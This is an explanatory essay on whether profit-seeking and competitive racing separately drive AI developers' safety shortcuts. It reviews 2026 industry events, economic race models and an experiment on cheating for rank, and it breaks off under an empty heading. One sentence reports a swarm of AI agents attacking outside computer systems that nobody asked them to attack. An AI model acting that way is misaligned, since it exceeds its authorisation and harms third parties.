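# Whether profit-seeking and competitive racing can be separated as causes of AI risk-taking

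## What profit-seeking, racing and safety shortcuts are, and what separating them means

Frontier developers are the organisations that build the most capable general AI models of their time. In 2026 they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX. They usually test a model for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour before releasing it, but critics, including some former employees, think they test too little. The two common explanations are that the companies cut safety work because it costs them money, and that they cut it because a less careful rival would otherwise overtake them.

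Profit-seeking and racing overlap as explanations, since money is a large part of what an AI company gains by beating its rivals, and people often give both at once. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), an essay in favour of slower development, describes the leading companies as "driven by market competition and a need to pay off their debts". Combining the two is good enough for many purposes, but not for choosing a remedy, because companies can keep racing even after their profit-seeking is curbed, and measures to stop the racing can look much like a cartel.

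### Two accounts and their remedies

An exchange from September 2026 shows the disagreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make such risks more acute. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-level access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek terms with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once, but the rest of the plan depends on other developers slowing down too. That dependence matters if racing is the cause,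 because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI laboratories had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means of slowing down. The signers wrote of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by defecting but both end up worse off than if neither had.

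Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, quoted Amodei's sentence about the race to the bottom and agreed with it, but drew a different lesson. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) granted that Amodei's worry is genuine but judged that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was not worried enough to wait. Karpf expects that evaluators with desks at Anthropic and no government behind them would end up applying for jobs there. He favors regulators who enforce rules and hold companies liable for the harm their products do. Both writers think that there is a race and that commerce intensifies it, but they disagree about which part of this to act on and whom to trust to do it.

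If developers take safety shortcuts for profit, the remedy is to change what they or their owners gain from doing so. Lawmakers can make developers pay for the harm they cause, or founders can set a developer up as a nonprofit. If competition drives the shortcuts, a rule that binds only one developer lets a rival take the lead, so the remedy has to bind all developers at once. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) recommends both kinds of remedy. It proposes using liability to align the firms' joint interest with society's, then weakening the advantage of moving first, or regulating releases directly, to stop the firms from rushing one another.

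Liability is a remedy for externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on others and that the decision-maker therefore does not count. Choi and colleagues measure the harm externality of an unsafe AI system as the gap between the damage to society and the part for which the firm is liable. For extreme damage, that gap may be impossible to close, because no company can pay more than it and its insurers have. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic told investors when it registered its shares for sale that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

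A change of ownership has a different weakness, which is that competition may still push the firm toward bad conduct. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argued that people often blame greed for conduct that competition has spread. When one firm hires children and cuts its prices, its competitors earn less, and their owners have less money to spend on behaving ethically. He also gave the example of American universities, which have no shareholders but took up commercial sport and commercial research because the money helps them compete for professors and students. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, disagree about profitable firms. They show that if prices can move freely, fiercer competition doesn't change these firms' ethical choices, because scruples lose them more customers but each customer is worth less. Not-for-profits have to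 break even, so where customers reward bad conduct, intense competition leads them to copy their less scrupulous rivals. On either theory, turning one AI developer into a nonprofit while leaving its competitors as they are might achieve little.

An agreement that binds all developers at once can be challenged under antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay and the approving replies of three rival executives, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google. They called the slowdown an illegal agreement among competitors that would reduce the value of what subscribers pay for. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that their lead lawyer objected to leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" between for-profit companies. Amodei had foreseen the difficulty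 and asked for a narrow legal waiver, and the plaintiffs said they did not object to companies seeking an exemption or asking for regulation. People who blame rivalry for the risk-taking will see such an agreement as a truce, while those who blame profit will see it as collusion. A complaint filed in November by Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits does not depend on which cause is to blame. It asks a Californian court for an order against five developers together, which would restrain them whatever their reasons but would not bind developers outside the court's reach.

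### The terms

*Profit-seeking* means that an organisation chooses what it expects will earn more money for itself or its owners, whether or not it has rivals. A company with the only useful AI model on the market would be seeking profit if it skipped a month of testing to start charging subscribers a month sooner.

*Racing* means acting faster because the reward, whatever it is, depends on arriving before others or staying ahead of them. A laboratory is racing if it brings a release forward by two weeks because it hears that a competitor is nearly ready, even if it gives the model away.

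The *prize* is what the winner of a race gains over the losers: market profit, credit, power, or influence over how people use the technology. The first researcher to build a new kind of model gets the credit even if someone else gets the revenue. Part of the prize may be that another party doesn't get the technology. For example, one reason Amodei gives for building AI at all is that abstaining would leave it to authoritarian powers.

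A race is *winner-take-all* when the first to arrive gets all or nearly all of the prize. The usual AI example is a system so far beyond human ability that its owner could turn a short lead into a permanent one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats this possibility as a reason otherwise responsible people might cut corners. Today's market for AI services looks less extreme, with several companies selling comparable models. Choi and colleagues assume only that the first company to release a model gets a larger share of customers. They give three reasons the share might last: users' data improve the model, a good model helps its makers build the next one, and customers who are used to one assistant find it hard to switch.

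A *safety shortcut* is a test, precaution or delay that a developer drops or shortens although it expects this to raise the risk of harm. Swan, in *Safety Versus Profits*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI allowed about six months for testing GPT-4 but gave some testers of the later o3 model less than a week. This meets the definition only if OpenAI expected the shorter testing to raise the risk, though it is probably what most people have in mind when they complain of shortcuts. If better tools had made a week as informative as six months, the change was not a shortcut. Omitting a test that the developer never thought of is not a shortcut either. Outsiders seldom know what a company believed about the risk, even when they know how long it spent on testing.

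Profit-seeking is a motive, while racing is a response to a situation in which the developer's chance of getting what it wants depends on others. Suppose a finished model would earn $10 million a month, and the developer is considering one more month of tests. Without a rival, the delay costs $10 million. Adding a rival changes the developer's situation but not its motive. If the rival would use the month to win a fifth of the customers and keep them for two years, the delay costs a further $2 million a month for 24 months, bringing the total to $58 million.

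Profit-seeking and racing also interact in this example, meaning that the effect of one depends on how much of the other is present. The extra $48 million influences the decision only if the developer both cares about money and has a rival, so its effect can't be attributed to either cause alone.

### The argument that they cannot come apart

Some observers think distinguishing profit-seeking from racing is pointless for AI companies. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that scaling AI will cost more than $7 trillion over five years. Mills writes that the laboratories will have to earn a profit on that investment, "which means outpacing competitors". The argument is strongest in a winner-take-all market, where the company that comes second earns almost nothing, so the only way to make money is to come first. Every act that serves one aim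 then serves the other, and an outside observer could not tell whether the company was pursuing profit or trying to win.

People also race for things other than profit. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching site, lists several in its account of why AI developers hurry. A scientist may find it hard to stop for six months and see a competitor publish first. Elon Musk has reasoned that if somebody is going to build a machine with general intelligence, he might as well try to be the one. Governments also have motives other than profit. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a remark from the US Treasury about competition with China: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes both kinds of motive in its definition of an AI race, which covers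 developers and states that compete for "strategic or economic advantage".

The reply seems partly right, but it does not quite address the argument, which was about companies with investors to repay. A better answer is that the argument depends on the assumption that the winner takes all. If second place is still profitable, a company that wants money can have reasons to be careful that a company that only wants to be first does not have. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) makes roughly this point, saying that safe AI may be somewhat profitable if customers insist on it or companies fear costly regulation, and that racing distorts that calculation. In a market where second place is profitable, the desire for profit and the pressure to race can push the same company in opposite directions.

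### Three questions under one wording

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "can they be separated?", which may mean any of three things.

Separating profit-seeking from racing may mean showing that each can exist without the other. One clear example of profit-seeking without racing and one of racing without profit-seeking settle this, and neither has to involve AI.

Separating the two causes may mean asking whether removing one would change the number of shortcuts. Legislators need to know this, but it is harder to answer because it depends on the case. In the earlier example, suppose the developer expects the extra month of tests to save it $30 million in lawsuits and lost reputation. Alone on the market, it would run the tests, because they cost only $10 million. Facing the rival, it would skip them, because they cost $58 million. Removing the rival would therefore prevent the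 shortcut, and so would removing the developer's interest in money, provided it had no other reason to mind coming second. If the expected saving were only $5 million, the developer would skip the tests with or without a rival, so removing the rival would not prevent the shortcut.

Separating them could also mean giving each a share of the blame, say 60 per cent for profit and 40 for racing. In the $30 million version, the shortcut needed both pressures, so it is not obvious what such percentages would measure. Philosophers of causation know this difficulty from other settings.

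An answer to one of these questions is easily mistaken for an answer to another. Scientists race without hope of profit, which proves that racing can exist without profit-seeking but leaves open whether OpenAI would test its models for longer if it had no investors. Mills holds that profit and racing are entangled in every frontier company today, but this does not show that a law aimed at one of them would fail.

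### Four combinations

Either pressure can be present or absent, which gives four kinds of case.

| | Rivals to beat | No rival to beat |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks profit** | Both: OpenAI since it took investors; Anthropic in 2026 | Profit only: PG&E's gas pipelines |
| **Does not seek profit** | Racing only: biologists working out protein structures; the moon race | Neither: a public AI project with no close rival, which exists only as a proposal |

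PG&E, a Californian utility, has its region's gas pipelines to itself, so it had no competitor to beat by saving money on inspections. The biologists compete to publish first, for credit rather than sales. The American and Soviet space programmes had no shareholders. None of these cases completely isolates one pressure, since a scientist with a famous result may get a better salary, but in each case one pressure is weak enough for us to see the effect of the other. Economic models and laboratory experiments can remove a pressure altogether, but they are artificial.

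The companies that people argue about are all in the cell marked "both", where the effects of profit-seeking and racing are hard to separate. Two possible causes are confounded when they change together, so that nobody can work out the effect of each from what happened. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, then took on investors over much the same years as it acquired strong commercial rivals. If its testing declined over that period, either profit-seeking or racing could explain the decline.

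Executives' statements about their motives are of limited help in separating the two causes. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings about AI before they had companies to promote, so the warnings cannot have begun as a way to raise the share price. This reasoning is sound because it checks whether the conduct occurred when the supposed cause was absent. But it explains only the warnings, and a person who sincerely fears a technology may still shorten a test of it. Calls for regulation are ambiguous too. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by three economists in which firms may favour common rules because the rules free them from having to keep pace with each other. A company in that position might ask for regulation out of concern for the public or for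 its earnings, and the request alone would not show which.

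## Economic models that remove one pressure at a time

An economist can remove a company's rivals from a model by changing a number and solving the equations again. The answer depends on the model's assumptions, though, and in models of AI races many of the important numbers are guesses.

### Teams that give up safety to finish first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which reflects its skill and resources, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

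A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is a number between 0 and 1 that Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that cutting safety would not change who wins. When μ is small, a slightly less careful team can easily overtake the others.

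In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because researchers knew their resources but not how hard it would be to build AI. Since all the teams are in the same position, they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, and compare what it gains with what it loses.

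The gain comes from a better chance of winning, which rises by ε/μ. A team gets s on average if it wins and s(1 − e) if an equally careful rival wins, so winning is worth se more than losing. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/μ.

The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n. In those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, so the loss is ε/n.

The teams stop adjusting their safety when the gain equals the loss, that is, when se/μ = 1/n. Solving for s gives

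s = μ/(en)

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If μ is larger than en, the formula would give a safety level above 1, so the teams choose total safety.

With μ = 1, two teams at full enmity (e = 1) choose s = 0.5 and face a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the two teams choose total safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero. Five teams at the same enmity of 0.5 choose s = 0.4 and face a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

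The algebra for enmity (e) is the same whether a team minds losing out of hatred or for any other reason. A company that cares only about money and earns nothing unless it finishes first has e = 1, because a rival's success and a disaster both leave it with nothing. A government that dreads an adversary's victory as much as a disaster also has e = 1. A laboratory that would be content with any safe winner has e = 0, and it chooses total safety if its competitors feel the same way, however many there are. Armstrong and colleagues do not make this point, but if their formula is read this way, a race between such companies carries the same risk as one between such governments, and someone who saw only the safety levels could not tell whether the racers wanted money.

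The same reading covers markets in which losing companies still earn money. If the losers of a commercial race keep 60 per cent of what the winner gets, then e = 0.4, and two companies with μ = 1 take no risks. Five companies would take no risks only if the losers kept at least 80 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the race is more dangerous when teams have information about capability. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team learns its own capability, because a weak team then knows it must take risks to win. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team cuts its safety when it sees another team close behind, and the chance of disaster is also 67 per cent.

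This model cannot represent a developer taking a shortcut to save money. The only downside of precautions in the model is that they make a team less likely to win the race, so a team with no rivals would always choose total safety. The model therefore allows racing without profit-seeking, but it rules out by assumption any harm from profit-seeking without racing.

### One seller, two partners and two competitors

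In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm has a reason to hurry even without competitors. The firm can release its AI in the first of two periods, or spend that period testing and release in the second. The technology is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns the firm a profit of 1 in each period it is on sale. An unsafe product does damage D to society, and the firm pays L of that in liability, then withdraws the product. Testing may miss a fault but never flags a safe product as unsafe.

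A monopolist whose tests are perfect loses one period of profit if it waits to test. It therefore releases without testing whenever its expected first-period profit, (1 − λ) − λL, is positive. Here λ is the chance of a fault, L is the firm's liability, and amounts are measured in units of one period's profit from a safe product. If a fault would do damage of 10, the firm is liable for only 1 of it, and consumers gain as much from a safe product as the firm does, the monopolist skips the test when the chance of a fault is below 50 per cent. A planner who counted everybody's gains and losses would skip it only below 17 per cent. Between 17 and 50 per cent, the firm takes a safety shortcut for profit alone, since it has no rival. Raising its liability to 5 would make its threshold match the planner's. In general, the right liability is D/(1 + C), where D is the full damage and C is what consumers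 gain. This is less than D because the firm also ignores the benefit to its customers.

Choi and colleagues then add a second firm and compare two situations. In one, the firms decide together when to release, to maximise their joint profit. In the other, each firm decides for itself. The firms seek profit equally in both, so any difference in timing must come from rivalry.

In a numerical example using their formulas, each firm independently has a 52 per cent chance of a fault, and liability equals one period's profit. A release in the first period then loses 0.04 of a period's profit on average (0.48 in expected profit minus 0.52 in expected liability). If the tests are perfect, a monopolist would wait, and so would two firms that decide together.

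Two competitors also have to consider market share. Both products are safe with probability 0.48 × 0.48, or 23 per cent, and in that case a firm that released early while its rival waited keeps the larger part of the market in the second period. If it keeps 70 per cent instead of half, the extra 20 per cent is worth 0.23 × 0.2, or about 0.046, which is more than the 0.04 the firm loses by releasing early. Each firm therefore skips the tests whatever it expects the other to do. When both skip them, they split the market equally, so neither gains the larger share that made the risk worthwhile.

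If the early firm would keep only 60 per cent, its advantage is worth about 0.023, which is too little to justify releasing alone. But if its rival is going to release early, the two firms will share the first-period loss, so joining in costs only 0.02. Both firms may therefore wait, or both may release untested products because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues attribute the second outcome to fear of missing out. An agreement to wait would hold here without penalties, since neither firm wants to go first, whereas at 70 per cent each firm would gain by breaking it. At 55 per cent both firms wait even without an agreement, and the rivalry does no harm.

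Competition can also make firms release later than they would if they acted together, when one firm's release reveals something about the other's product. AI developers use similar methods, so a fault in one model may well exist in its competitors. Suppose the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, the chance that they are unsafe is 62 per cent, and the tests catch 72 per cent of faults. Liability is still 1, and the early firm's later share is still 60 per cent. An immediate release would earn the firms 0.14 in total, because they would learn from the market whether their technology is safe. Waiting and testing would earn them only 0.08. But a firm that released alone would lose about 0.01 on average while its rival watched and earned 0.15, so neither is willing to go first.

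Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but entry is insufficient only by the standard of the firms' joint profit. If the damage to society is much larger than the firms' liability, the public may benefit from the delay, and a merger would bring the risky release forward. Whether competition speeds up or delays a release depends mostly on how likely the technology is to be faulty. As the chance of a fault rises, competition at first tends to cause premature release, then delay, and finally has no effect, because the firms would not release early whether they competed or merged. When liability equals profit and both periods count equally, that last stage begins at a 73 per cent chance of a fault.

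### Removing the contest, or the disregard for other labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, is the most detailed attempt to divide an AI race into parts. It models three laboratories during what forecasters call takeoff, the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes its models more capable, and research that makes them safer. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, and the lab chooses how much of the rest goes to capability research. Putting more into capability research lets the lab finish earlier but leaves less time to learn how to make each new model safe.

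In Gan's model, a catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of every lab. If no catastrophe happens, every lab has a valuable business, and one lab also wins a commercial prize. Finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. In the main case, a lab with a one-year lead over a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds.

Gan asks how large a safety benefit would persuade a lab to take one more month. The benefit is a fall in hazard, the danger that builds up during takeoff. If the total hazard is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the amount by which the industry's hazard would fall if every lab took an extra month. The hurdle is the lowest V at which a lab will accept the delay.

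Suppose one of N labs slows down by a month. It is one of N sources of danger, so the industry's hazard falls by V/N. That protects the businesses of all N labs, but the lab that slowed down counts only the protection of its own business.

But a month's delay also costs the lab in two ways. Its earnings arrive a month later, which makes them worth less by the monthly discount rate, r. Its odds of winning the prize also fall, which costs it κ(N−1)π/N. Here κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain.

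The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least as large as r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

With three labs (N = 3), a discount rate of r = 0.25 per cent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, Gan's hurdle is about 8.3 per cent a month. Discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points and the contest for the prize contributes 7.5. The other 0.50 arises because each lab ignores the danger it creates for the other two, which Gan calls the hazard externality. A rule that slowed all three labs equally would protect them all without changing their odds of winning, so the hurdle for the group is only 0.25 per cent a month.

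Gan then solves the model with each force present or absent.

| What the labs respond to | Hurdle (per cent a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality (racing) | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

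Going from the race to the common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The share due to the contest depends on when it is removed. Removing it from the full race lowers the probability from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 63 of the 69 points, or 91 per cent. If each lab is first made to count all the danger it creates, removing the contest lowers the probability from 33 to 6 per cent, which is 27 of the 69 points, or 39 per cent.

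Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the two forces interact. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will accept three times as much danger for the same improvement in its odds. The contest therefore adds 7.5 to the hurdle with the externality and only 2.5 without it. Gan also reports the average of the two answers, 65 per cent, but averaging is a convention for dividing up the interaction and does not remove it.

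Gan separates racing from a disregard for harm to others, which a nonprofit laboratory could share, so the 91 and 39 per cent do not divide the blame between racing and profit-seeking. Removing the contest does end the racing, since the prize then goes to a lab at random and finishing early no longer helps. But the desire for money is present in all four rows of the table, even under the common rule, which Gan defines as the single pace that maximises the labs' joint payoff. The equations would be the same if the labs were competing for glory instead. The calculation also leaves out losses to the public, so even the 6 per cent is the risk that suits the labs best, and the public might want it lower.

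### What the speed of a race reveals

In Gan's formula, the prize share π resembles the profit motive, and κ, the sensitivity of the odds of winning to a lead, resembles racing. The two appear only multiplied together, so an observer who knew how fast the labs work could at best calculate their product. The labs might be after a large prize that an early finish makes somewhat more likely, or a smaller one that nearly always goes to the leader. Gan's labs would race just as hard if the prize were half as large a share of what they stand to gain and a one-year lead gave a lab six times a rival's odds instead of 2.5 times.

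Although nobody can say whether profit or racing is causing the risk-taking, legislators may not need to know, because a remedy for either can do the same amount of good. Gan calculates the effect of halving the prize share, as a tax on the winner might, and of halving the sensitivity, perhaps by making it easier for customers to change supplier. Either change cuts capability research from 50 per cent of computing power to about 8 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 49 per cent.

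None of these percentages is an estimate of the real risk. The 18-month takeoff, the three companies and the 75 per cent probability come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and sets κ to produce that share. In the model, the contest therefore accounts for any speed that discounting and the hazard externality don't explain. If real labs hurry because they think the danger is small, a calculation like this one would wrongly attribute their speed to the contest.

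The assumed level of danger therefore matters a great deal. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed, and the common rule now lowers the probability to 3.8 per cent. The contest accounts for 69 per cent of the difference if it is removed first and 20 per cent if it is removed after the hazard externality. The average is 44 per cent, so the externality explains more than the contest, the reverse of the main case.

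If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, impatience and disregard for the other labs are enough to make each lab devote more than half its computing power to capability research, even without the contest. Gan notes that median estimates of catastrophic risk in surveys of AI researchers are between 5 and 10 per cent. Those surveys did not ask specifically about a full-speed takeoff, which Gan expects to be more dangerous. Still, if the median estimates are used as the input, the contest plays no role in explaining why labs devote that much to capability research.

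Gan also relies on the assumption that delay makes AI safer. This holds in the main case because safety knowledge keeps accumulating while the labs go slowly. If it did not accumulate, delay would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems, and neither racing labs nor a common rule would slow development. Also, if takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs settle on spending half their computing power on capability research.

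One of Gan's results suggests that immediate publication could end the race without removing the rivals or their profit motive. If every lab published its capability findings as soon as it had them, no lab could get ahead. All the labs would be working on one shared technology, so each would also bear the full danger that its research added. Gan finds that they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work secret, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

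### The White House Accord in Gan's model

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI (the AI division of SpaceX) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

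The accord has four layers. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The accord includes a remark that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time, but it sets no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop their models.

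Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. A lab that has passed its audits still improves its odds of winning the prize by finishing sooner, so its hurdle stays at 8.3 per cent a month. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this, because each lab would still choose its own speed.

The audits could also reduce risk by getting the labs to do more safety research. Gan models this by raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 per cent. It would fall further if the labs did not react, but greater safety makes speed less dangerous, so they raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their computing power. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability would be about 4 per cent. When Gan instead assumes that audits make safety research more productive,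 the labs also race faster, which cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the benefit.

This is a judgement about incentives, not about how good the audits will be. Gan does not model the auditors or the board committees, so the model doesn't cover cases where an auditor persuades a company to postpone a dangerous release. The conclusion also depends on racing being the main problem. If companies took shortcuts mostly because nobody inside the firm was checking, four layers of checking could help a good deal.

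Gan's model also suggests that a promise by one company to go slower would have limited effect. If one of the three labs cut its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as if the same limit applied to all three.

### Competition that makes products safer

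Companies can compete over AI products without racing to finish first. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies a market in which one company supplies a language model and several other firms build services with it. One example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot saves them money but occasionally gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. Both the supplier and the agencies can pay for more training data to make such accidents rarer.

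In Tsoy's model, profit-seeking leads to more safety because accidents cost the agencies money, and rivalry strengthens the effect. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from the others. If the agencies decided together how much to spend on safety, they would not count the gains that come at one another's expense, and Tsoy finds that they would generally spend less than they do as competitors.

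The supplier may spend too little on safety. In Tsoy's basic version, it does not suffer when an agency's chatbot makes a mistake, and it benefits from safety only through the fee it negotiates with each agency, which does not reflect the full value of safer training to the agencies and their customers. Frontier developers are in the supplier's position when they sell access to their models, so the encouraging result applies more to their business customers than to them. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety raises spending, though a very strict one could drive the supplier out of the market.

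Tsoy's results cover everyday errors and explicitly exclude catastrophes, which probably explains much of the difference from Gan's. A travel agency whose chatbot makes mistakes soon loses customers, because they can still go elsewhere. A lab in Gan's model keeps the benefit of speed but shares the danger with everyone. Firms in both models try to take business from their rivals, but the agency does this by being more reliable and the lab by being earlier.

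### How many firms

Changing the number of firms looks like the most direct way to change the amount of racing while keeping each firm's interest in money the same. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) does this in a model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger fraction of its share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

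Gan finds the same tendency with a different set-up, in which each new lab brings its own computing power. Two labs spend 11 per cent of their computing power on capability research and face a 53 per cent probability of catastrophe. The probability rises to 75 per cent with three labs and 81 per cent with four or five. Besides changing the rivalry, an additional lab makes each lab responsible for a smaller part of the total danger, so each ignores more of the harm it does. This second effect is small in Gan's numbers. Going from two labs to three raises the hurdle by 3.25 percentage points, and rivalry accounts for 3 of them.

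Armstrong and colleagues found that adding competitors can reduce the danger when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With enmity at 0.5 and μ = 5, their formula gives a 3 per cent chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. This holds only when capability matters much more than risk-taking.

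Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful than Gan about what one careful firm can do. According to UChicago News, their work suggests that a firm that convincingly commits to moving slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can benefit them all. In Gan's model, the reaction to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab's business is worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's main case is exactly at that boundary. The two models therefore have different implications for unilateral restraint, and choosing between them would require knowing how much more the leading AI company will earn than the others.

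Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Below it, firms can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. The cutoff matters for policy because giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but makes it safer on one side of the cutoff and more dangerous on the other. According to UChicago News, extra resources are more likely to help when there are few firms, because the firms can then work on safety as well as speed.

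In Dziuda's explanation, firms race at a loss because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. Each firm is still seeking profit, since it does what pays best given what the others do. But together the firms would be richer if none of them built the technology. In such an industry, a law that stopped the race would benefit shareholders as well as the public.

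## Laboratory races with and without money for the winner

Economic models predict what people will do from assumptions about what they want, while experiments can test how people behave. Researchers can randomly assign people to conditions that differ only in whether they have a rival or only in whether the winner gets money, so the two causes are not confounded as they are in OpenAI's history.

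### Cheating for an unpaid rank

*The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (Charness, Masclet and Villeval, 2013) describes a competition in which winners earned no extra money. The researchers recruited 585 undergraduates in Rennes and Lyon to decode numbers into letters, a task they chose because it was boring. Each session had ten periods of up to two minutes. In each period, participants joined a new group of three and received a flat wage of one euro, even if they ignored the task and read the magazines in their cubicle.

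Some participants saw only their own output. Others saw the output of all three group members after each period, so they knew who had come first and last. Later groups could see how often each person had held those places, so a small reputation was at stake. In some sessions the computer also gave the best performer a gold medal and the worst a donkey hat.

Two versions of the experiment let participants pay to change the ranking. In one, they could buy extra units for their own score, and the rest of the group could see this. In the other, they could anonymously reduce someone else's score. Each unit added or removed cost five cents. A participant who cared only about money would have paid for neither, because a better rank brought no income.

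| | Inflated own score | Sabotaged others |
|---|---|---|
| **Ranking only** | | |
| Did so in a given period | 15% | 7% |
| Did so at least once in ten periods | 35% | 35% |
| Average spending when they did, as a share of the period's wage | 28% | 20% |
| **Ranking with medals and donkey hats** | | |
| Did so in a given period | 15% | 14% |
| Did so at least once in ten periods | 41% | 51% |
| Average spending when they did, as a share of the period's wage | 26% | 26% |

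Rivalry also made people work harder. Without the medals, average output rose from 23 units a period to 29 when participants could see the ranking. When they could also sabotage one another, output was only about 25, partly because the prospect of sabotage discouraged people from working.

Charness and colleagues argue that students did not buy points just out of boredom, because the purchases depended on the ranking. Saboteurs tended to target the person directly above them or someone with the same score, and people in second or third place bought more extra units than people in first. But no version of the experiment offered the purchases while hiding the ranking, so it is unclear how many people would have bought points without a rank to improve.

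Participants grouped only with people from their own school sabotaged less but inflated their own scores more. They seem to have competed just as hard but avoided harming their peers directly.

The experiment clearly shows rivalry causing misconduct without a financial reward, but it does not show that money is unimportant. Charness and colleagues note that in earlier experiments with cash prizes, sabotage became more common as the prizes grew. The rules also allowed participants to buy points, and doing so endangered nobody, so it differs from taking a safety shortcut.

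### How much difference a rival makes

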